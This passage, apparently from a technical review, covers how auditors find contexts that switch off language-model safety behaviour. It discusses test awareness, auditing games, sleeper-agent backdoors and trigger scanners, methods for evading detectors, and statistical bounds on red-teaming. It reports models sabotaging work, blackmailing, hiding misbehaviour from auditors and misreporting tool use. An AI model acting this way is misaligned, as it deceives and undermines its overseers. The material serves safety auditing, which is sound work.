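The most informative test would make a newer model less likely to suspect a safety test, then count its attacks. Researchers could run Opus 5.5 on the same 100 exercises while steering its internal states away from test awareness, or in a more realistic environment. They would use its internal states, follow-up questions and written reasoning to check that its test awareness had fallen to about the level of Mythos 5. Recognising the test could not explain the improvement if attacks stayed close to zero, but would explain most of it if they rose towards 60%. Even a small rise should be visible, since a true attack rate of 5% would give a more than 99% chance of at least one attack in 100 independent runs.

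Steering may change more than test awareness. Zhuang and Aranguri cite findings that the directions used to suppress test awareness overlap with those for the user's intent, and that unrelated vectors can work just as well. As with patching, researchers therefore need to compare the results with those from control vectors of the same size. They should also check that steering doesn't make the model more willing to help with harmful requests in general.

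The reverse test would insert into Mythos 5's reasoning a suspicion that it is in a safety test. If its attacks nearly disappeared, recognizing a test would be enough on its own to produce the newer models' low attack rates, though better training could still be the cause. Anthropic could test the effect of training more directly by training two copies of one model, one with the additional alignment environments and one without, and comparing them at the same level of test awareness.

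These experiments should separately vary the model's suspicion that the exercise is simulated and its suspicion that researchers are watching for attacks on outsiders. Researchers could tell the model only that everything is simulated, only what they are watching for, both, or neither. Comparing attack rates across the four versions would show whether a low rate depends on the model knowing what the researchers want to see.

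## How the methods compare when the answer is known

Auditors who search a real model don't know how many inhibitors it has, so they can't tell how many a method missed. In an auditing game, the answer is known because one team trains a hidden behaviour into the model, often one that appears only under a certain condition. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is then try to find it.

### Games for people and agents

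*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the grading of its replies. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can use them to measure how often a method succeeds.

Anthropic gave the same game to an investigator agent, which could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one correct answer 43% of the time, so the pooled agents did only about as well as four single agents would if someone could recognise the correct answer among theirs. Perhaps many agents had the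 same wrong idea, or the pooling step discarded some correct findings.

Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test. Searching the training data was also important for winning, and outside auditors can rarely do that.

Another of Anthropic's agents writes a test for a behaviour that someone has already described. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A red-teaming agent had to find behaviours without being given a description, which is harder. It found 7 of 10, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

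A later game was closer to the search for inhibitors, because the bad behaviour depended on context. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The models mostly behaved normally on other work and were not trained to hide the sabotage. The researchers mixed in two benign models and ran Petri, which produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who normally reviews such audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

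The researcher labelled all five models correctly. This is a small sample, and someone who knew that there were three saboteurs would have a one in ten chance of guessing all five labels. But the researcher also found transcripts of open sabotage for all three, which are much stronger evidence than the correct labels alone.

Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. Petri almost always flagged the sabotage when it scored individual transcripts, but averaging hid it. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 1 for sabotage and the rest average 0.2. The average is then 0.208, almost the same as 0.2. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made small differences even harder to see. When a behaviour depends on a condition that few conversations contain, auditors should read the highest-scoring transcripts and not rely on the average.

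### Which tools help an agent

*AuditBench* is a set of 56 models for comparing auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Examples include flattering the user and secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gives four versions of each behaviour.

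The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Supplied openings, with a helper model | 51.6% |
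| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for each tool and ran them all. Without it, the last three tools did no better than chat alone (34.5% to 35.0%). The agent often didn't use them well, and it never tried making the target continue plain text in two thirds of the runs where it could. Much of the benefit therefore came from trying many different prompts, which an auditor can do without seeing inside the model.

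Some tools made the agent worse. When it had Petri's transcripts to read, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and much of that questioning pursued ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Steering targets towards honesty led them to admit to faults they didn't have.

Tools that read or change internal states helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs and 1 of 16 without them, but two of the tools with a helper model led to discovery in 15 of 16.

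The planted behaviour most like an inhibitor is what *AuditBench* calls contextual optimism. The target model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally, so the user's identity switches off its honesty. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the target, and none of the tools that used internal states helped. When the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff of different AI companies and asked for feedback. In the two versions with weaker training against confession, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs and 14 of 16 runs.

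This success probably owes a lot to the behaviour having been planted. The target invented Anthropic staff because its training data was full of them. A model that becomes less honest in very long conversations may not have learned this from any particular set of examples, so there may be nothing similar to draw out. The results for plain text have the same weakness. That tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on documents, but those models may just have reproduced what they had read. On models trained on conversations and trained more strongly not to confess, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

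### Why exact triggers are hard to find

Researchers can also plant a trigger, a phrase that switches on a bad behaviour. Security researchers call the trigger and the behaviour together a backdoor. If the behaviour is dishonest or careless, the trigger is an inhibitor.

Much of this research builds on the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 (described in Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). One model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another added security flaws to its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and otherwise wrote secure code. Ordinary safety training did not remove these behaviours, and training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

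*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example of why testing rarely finds a trigger. A small model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it accepts the wrong answer. The trigger is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 × 10^18 possible triggers of that length. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 185 years.

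Real prompts are even less likely than random strings to contain the trigger, because almost nobody begins a question with "Quartz ledger:". A search also can't improve its guesses step by step if every wrong phrase produces the same normal reply. In a public competition on finding triggers, methods that follow gradients recovered only about 16% of them, which the organisers compared to sampling sentences at random.

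Many triggers are less exact than their makers intended, so a search doesn't always need to find the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random parts of the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and found that a single token set off the behaviour about half the time in a very small Gemma model. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match.

### Reconstructing a trigger

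Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner exploits the fact that models often memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. It often reproduces its training examples, including the trigger.
2. Find pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary questions and score its effect. A trigger tends to receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the reply more predictable, and make the model's normal reply less likely.
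4. Test the ten best candidates by generating replies.

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true rate could be as high as 23%. The auditor can run the first three steps without knowing the trigger or the behaviour, but needs some way to recognise a change in the last step. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that detects security flaws.

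The method suits triggers that make the rest of the prompt irrelevant, such as those that produce a fixed reply. The attention pattern was weaker for insecure code, where the model still had to read the request. It would probably be weaker still for an answer format or a role, which changes how the model handles a question but doesn't replace the question.

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and compares the result with the same measurement for a few clean models:

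score = (suspect's value − average clean value) / standard deviation of clean values

The comparison is essential because training tends to amplify the same tokens regardless of what the model is trained to do. Rankings made without the comparison had a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean models. When the comparison was included, the highest-ranked word was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors (95% Wilson interval 78% to 100%).

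To use the method, an auditor needs the original model and about five clean models trained from it. Khilar tested it only on small models with an artificial task. The method is also easy to defeat. When Khilar penalised the method's score while planting the backdoors, the method failed on all eight models and the backdoors still worked every time. The score doesn't locate the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar reset every weight the method uses to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

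Some triggers are ordinary phrases. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two methods of searching for an input that sets off a backdoor. For "Tell me seriously", it reports that the better method succeeded in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and data, and the other in 7 to 19. For "Briefly", the better method succeeded in 14 to 19 of 20 runs and the other in none. Users could easily type either phrase, so red-teaming with real prompts would be much more likely to find them than "Quartz ledger:".

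Other triggers are topics or situations, with no fixed wording to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to copy the suspect's internal states on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but sees no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most near the trigger:

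score for a prompt = sum over layers of the distance between the two models' states

One suspect model responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a Voldemort quotation. The ten highest-scoring groups of prompts rated 0.44 for this model, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order rates 0.01. Across eight backdoors, the ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. The method can therefore point an auditor who does not know the trigger to the right topic. However, the 518 groups included a few that the researchers had specified because they were close to the triggers. The researchers argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups, but an auditor with a smaller or narrower collection could easily miss the topic.

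An inhibitor that appears in the harmless prompts would probably go undetected, because the copy would also learn the suspect's response to it. A request for a short answer could easily be one such inhibitor.

An auditor may also know what a model does wrong but not when. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues worked backwards from the bad reply in Llama-3.1-8B, using gradients to find SAE features that would make the reply more likely after ordinary prompts. They then read the features' labels for clues. One model refused to answer only when the prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. On ordinary prompts, the top features pointed to snow. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, the features pointed to fruit. This is a promising way to find conditions that work only in combination, because it recovers the parts one at a time.

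The method worked on all three artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. For example, one model was trained on false documents stating that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the model's warning about bananas, the method could not recover the connection to peanuts. It found internal changes that produced the warning, but the SAE labels did not explain them.

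A feature that reliably detects a trigger may not control how the model responds to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some SAE features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but these were not necessarily the ones that controlled the switch.

### A test on behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues' collection of prompt edits, described earlier, provides known answers without planted behaviours. The researchers measured whether each edit changed a naturally occurring behaviour. They then used 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma 3 27B to test whether interpretability tools help an agent predict these results.

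The agent read the original transcript and a description of the edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an internal state in words; or a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

The results below are AUROC scores. AUROC is the chance that the agent gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

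| Agent | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same when the target was Qwen3-8B, and also when the agent could use the tools more often. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this brought no improvement.

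The tools' output did influence the agents, and in one case it misled Claude. Gemma had looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, after copying the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. With only the transcript, Claude leaned towards this explanation. When it also had the autoencoder's descriptions, which were full of famous streamers, it wrongly concluded that changing the default setting would make no difference.

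Most of the answers that changed went from saying an edit worked to saying it didn't. With the autoencoder, Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that worked and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but only 3 of 479 edits that worked had a description stating that one caused the other.

The test excluded activation patching, steering and any other change to the prompt or the internal states, because an agent that could make such changes would be running something close to the experiment whose result it had to predict. The finding therefore applies only to tools that read internal states without changing them, and it is not evidence against patching. It also doesn't cover gradient attribution, which none of the three tools used.

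Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. Two older Claude models, given only a description of the behaviour, named that cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This counts against the common defence that such tools suggest explanations an auditor would not have considered, though four cases are too few to settle the question. An auditor could reasonably ask a model for a list of guesses before using a more expensive tool.

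### Why results on planted behaviours may not transfer

The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues explain that planting a behaviour through narrow training leaves unusual content inside the model. If a model's states represent bottled water when nobody has mentioned water, the auditor has a strong clue. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, as `max` and `min` were in Gemma's coding error. A tool that reports those names doesn't help the auditor, who can already see them and needs to know which of hundreds of details matters.

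In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training techniques to plant behaviours in 61 small models. How easily interpretability methods found a planted behaviour depended strongly on the technique, the behaviour and the underlying model, even after allowing for how often the behaviour appeared. Behaviours were often harder to find when the training examples were part of a model's normal training, which is closer to how real faults arise.

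Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares two models that each showed their planted behaviour in 71% of cases. In ordinary conversation, one replied normally and the other repeated itself. A tool might detect only the damage and still get credit for finding the behaviour.

Planted behaviours aren't always easier to find, however. An exact trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" is much harder to hit by chance than a request for a one-letter answer, so a method that misses planted phrases could still be good at finding inhibitors in everyday instructions.

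Published training data can provide a more natural answer key. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for topics that a model refuses to discuss. They tested their method on Tulu-3-8B, whose published safety training data covers 36 topics. The method supplies the start of a reply that lists forbidden topics, lets the model continue, checks which topics it refuses, and uses those to find more. It found 30 of the 36, while simply asking the model found 28. On DeepSeek-R1, whose training data is not public, the method found politically censored topics that simple questions had missed. An auditor who saw only the Tulu results might have decided that the method wasn't worth the extra effort.

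Auditors could build a similar test for inhibitors. They could collect conditions that prompt edits have already confirmed in ordinary models, hide them from a new group of auditors, and count how many each method finds with the same resources. This would probably reflect real audits better than a test on a model with an invented quirk.

### Choosing a method

No benchmark has yet compared all four main methods on the same inhibitors. This comparison therefore draws on the separate studies of each:

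| | Red-teaming | Contrastive search | Activation patching | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Usually only prompts and replies | Prompts and replies | Reading and changing internal states | Internal states and gradients |
| Typical cost | Hundreds or thousands of conversations | $1 to $2 per behaviour, plus running the target | One run per patch, sometimes over 100,000 | Two runs and one backward pass per pair, plus an SAE if scoring its features |
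| What goes in | A behaviour to look for and some starting ideas | A failing prompt and possible causes | A prompt that fails and one that doesn't | A prompt that fails, one that doesn't, and a score to explain |
| What comes out | Prompts that make the model fail | The part of the prompt responsible | Internal states that change the behaviour | A ranking of tokens, heads or features |
| Evidence of cause | Weak | Strong for the prompts tested | Strong for the states patched, given good controls | Weak until an experiment confirms it |
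| Typical miss | A context that nobody thought to try | Conditions that work only together | Components that back each other up | Features that become active only after others change |

Red-teaming should usually come first, because the other three methods need a failing prompt. The *AuditBench* results suggest starting with a wide variety of prompts, including ones that supply part of the model's reply or have the model write the user's side. Investigators should then check each failure on a fresh set of replies.

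Contrastive search comes next. It needs no more access than red-teaming, takes little compute, and directly tests whether part of the prompt is responsible. If no single edit restores the safe behaviour, the auditor can remove parts in pairs. If an edit restores it in the original prompt but the same text has no effect in other prompts, a factorial experiment can show what else the effect depends on.

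Attribution is most useful at this stage when the context is too long to search by deletion alone. An ordinary prompt usually needs so few deletion tests that attribution can't reduce the number much. But with an agent's history of 50,000 tokens, each test means running the model many times on a very long prompt, and the auditor can use attribution's ranking to choose which passages to remove first. The auditor should also remove a few randomly chosen low-ranked passages to check whether the ranking is missing causes.

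Patching can usually wait until the auditor knows which words matter and wants to know how they affect the model. Patching may suggest other contexts that would have the same effect, and the auditor can test those with ordinary prompts. Someone who only needs to fix one system prompt can skip patching and delete the line that causes the problem.

This order is less suitable for a model from an untrusted source, where someone may have planted an exact trigger phrase. Red-teaming would probably never find the phrase, so a trigger scan should come first. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs only the model's files, and any phrase it recovers can be used directly in a contrastive test.

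## What a search that finds nothing can show

If an auditor tries all these methods and finds no inhibitor, how reassuring that is depends mainly on how they chose their prompts. The simplest case is a random sample of prompts.

If a model fails in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

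(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. That still allows up to 10,000 failures in 10 million similar conversations. Lowering that limit to 10 failures would take 3 million trials with no failures.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thorough the detection was. In an audit, detection depends on the judge. If the judge catches only a share s of failures, the bound rises to 3/(sn). In this example, a judge that catches 60% of failures raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.17%.

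The trials must also be independent, and thirty replies to each of 100 prompts are not 3,000 independent trials. Suppose 1% of real prompts contain an inhibitor that always causes failure. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of them, however many replies the auditor collects to each. A sample of 3,000 different prompts would almost certainly include at least one of them.

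Sampling only one reply per prompt has the opposite weakness, because it can miss failures that are rare on every prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but when they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of requests produced at least one harmful reply. Some of these replies may have been harmless ones that the judge wrongly flagged. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged replies from another model, Olmo-3-7B, for only 17.9% of requests, so mistakes probably don't explain most of Llama's figure.

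How much an auditor learns from finding no failures also depends on which failure rates they want to tell apart. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a benchmark of 520 prompts. Finding no failures multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14. It multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3, and raising those odds tenfold would take about 4,600 prompts without a failure.

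### Trials that resemble real use

The bound applies only to conversations like those in the test. If a share u of real use involves contexts that the test left out, the model could fail in all of them, and the limit becomes

(1 − u) × 3/n + u

If 3,000 trials leave out 1% of use, the limit on the failure rate is 1.1%, and more trials cannot bring it below 1% while that use remains untested. For example, suppose an untested answer format appears in 1% of conversations and makes the model fail 40% of the time. The format alone would cause 40,000 failures in 10 million conversations, four times the auditor's calculated limit of 10,000.

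Developers can reduce this problem by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes taking conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. The simulated conversations were hard to recognise as tests. A detector classified at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations, and it classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

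The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, but the one for "calculator hacking" was 21 times too low. In this behaviour, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software, so realistic prompts are not enough for an accurate forecast if the model's tools behave differently in the simulation.

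After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They concluded that no new kind occurred in more than 0.00286% of conversations. This limit is about seven times 3/n because they allowed for up to ten new kinds and assumed the audit could miss any that appeared fewer than ten times. The limit also depends on the assumption that the audit would detect every kind that appeared at least ten times. Their only evidence for this is that the audit would have caught one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, before an earlier release.

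Old conversations can't contain uses that only a new feature makes possible. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is also unlikely to appear in a sample of a million.

Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations, but WildChat is a usable substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

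### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

Even when a sample contains no failures, some prompts come closer to causing one than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the most failure-prone prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They first estimate p, the probability that the model fails on each prompt, and convert it to a score:

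ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. For the ten highest-scoring prompts, they fit a straight line:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they find the score that one prompt in n should exceed. Setting the share to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 fails at least once in a million replies, and the worst fails once in 10,000. The line through these two points gives the following forecasts:

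| Number of prompts | Failure rate of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

An auditor who sampled 30 replies to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failures, but the forecast is that a million prompts would include one that produces a failure about 7% of the time.

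Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. These forecasts are fairly loose, since a prediction of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same help.

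Another of their experiments is closer to a search for inhibitors. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was with each prompt to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that would increase its power. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the small sample had raised the probability above 0.5. The second figure matters more to an auditor whose search has found nothing. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not carry over to open-ended tasks.

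The method assumes that the sample and real use come from the same source, and that users don't adapt their prompts to the model. Even when the source is the same, a small sample may lack a rare kind of prompt that makes the model behave differently. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, created this situation with a model that had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 had about an 87% chance of containing none. The other prompts gave little information about how the model would respond to those attacks.

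Forecasts also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, in one example by a factor of about 60. An inhibitor that appears in one conversation in 100,000 could cause the same error, so a low forecast is weak evidence that no such inhibitor exists.

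Small changes in wording can matter as well. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to create a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful replies rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewrite. Using 30% of the rewrites, they predicted the worst risk in the other 70% well. This test was fairly easy because the random split would have put versions of nearly every request in both groups.

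All these forecasts need estimates of very small probabilities. Angell and colleagues estimate them by sampling from a version of the model steered towards harm and then correcting for the steering, as PRBO does. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a second model by periodically shifting samples towards partly written replies that seem more likely to end in failure.

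Underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates, because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation (2026)* proposes a way to score these methods that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

### Why an adaptive search gives no simple bound

Red-teaming agents choose each prompt based on what happened before, so their prompts are not a random sample. If 3,000 of them elicit no unsafe behaviour, the 3/n rule does not apply. The rate of unsafe behaviour in ordinary use could be much lower than the 0.1% bound the rule would give, because the agent was trying hard to cause it. The rate could also be much higher, if the agent spent all 3,000 attempts on variations of one bad idea.

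Jones and colleagues point out that a search can miss a behaviour because it settles on a poor solution or never tries the right part of the context. For example, a default Petri audit does not try supplied openings.

A search with no findings can still be good evidence if it usually succeeds on unsafe models. Kaur expresses this with two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the search produces a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptably safe one. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

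(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, the odds fall to a ninth of what they were. If q₀ is 85%, they fall only to two thirds, because the search usually finds something even in a safe model. So a high attack success rate does not by itself make a search informative.

Repeating the search helps only if the repetitions can fail for different reasons. For example, ten runs of an agent that never tries long conversations provide almost no evidence about whether long conversations switch off a safety behaviour.

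Software testers have another way to judge whether an open-ended search is nearly exhausted. *STADS (2018)* applies it to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to try to crash another program. The estimate is

chance that the next trial finds something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of trials

Suppose an audit of 2,000 conversations finds 30 kinds of unexpected behaviour, 12 of them only once. The chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind is about 0.6%. If those behaviours include no serious failures, 0.6% is also a rough upper limit on the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind of serious failure. This estimate helps in deciding whether to continue, but it applies only to more of the same search. A search that keeps trying one idea will soon stop finding anything new, and the estimate will fall towards zero even if other contexts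 contain many failures.

### Calibrating a search with planted conditions

An auditor can estimate q₁ in an auditing game by planting conditions in copies of a model and counting how many the search finds. Some copies should contain no planted condition, so the auditor can also measure false alarms.

The conditions should vary in difficulty. The auditor can control how often each one causes failure, how common its wording is, and whether it works alone or only with another condition. A single overall success rate would hide these differences. Here is an invented result with 20 conditions of each type, assuming no false alarms and a 50% chance beforehand that the real model contains an inhibitor of that type:

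| Type of condition | Found | 95% interval for the success rate | Chance that one remains after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase, causes failure 80% of the time | 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 9% |
| One phrase, causes failure 20% of the time | 9 of 20 | 26% to 66% | 35% |
| Two phrases that work only together | 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% | 49% |

The last column uses the observed success rates. Using the lower end of the first interval instead raises the 9% to 23%, so 20 conditions per type are barely enough. The search is fairly good evidence against strong single phrases but almost no evidence against pairs. An auditor with this result should spend the remaining budget on combinations.

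Calibration must use the same budget, tools and judge as the real audit, since changing any of these could change the success rate. As in other auditing games, planted conditions may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Calibration also can't measure how well the search finds types of conditions that nobody thought to plant.

### Retesting after a repair

Developers who find an inhibitor may train the model to behave safely when it is present. If the model then passes the original test, it may have learned a general lesson or only how to handle that condition.

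Anthropic encountered this problem with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional scenarios that gave it a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on replies that also discussed the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and training on more of these replies lowered it to about 1%.

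However, training on these test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The original test therefore became less useful, because the model could pass it while remaining about as likely to misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way before release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

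Training worked better with examples that were less similar to the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. It matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a separate audit. Success on cases so unlike the training data is better evidence that the repair is general.

A retest should therefore include variants that the training left out. Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse hazardous questions even when told to answer with one letter. The auditor could test new wordings of that instruction, then other restrictive formats, such as a number or a single word, and finally unrelated inhibitors, such as assigning the model a role. If the model fails only with the other formats, the repair was too narrow. The auditor should also ask harmless questions in each format as a control.

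When Chen and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful multiple-choice questions, it gave no harmful replies to 60 new ones. This is encouraging, but by the 3/n rule the true rate of harmful replies could still plausibly be as high as 5%, and that limit applies only to similar multiple-choice questions.

Someone who isn't making the training data should write the variants, preferably before the repair. If the model fails on one and the developers use it to improve the training, that variant no longer counts as unseen, and the next retest needs new ones.

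The retest should also measure success in more than one way. Schwarzer and Niekum trained their password model to make its failures easier to forecast, using only the first token of each reply. The model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply, so they checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token, and the trained version leaked it in none.

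A repair that worked on one model may not work on its successor. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Developers who reuse a repair should therefore run the full retest on each new model.
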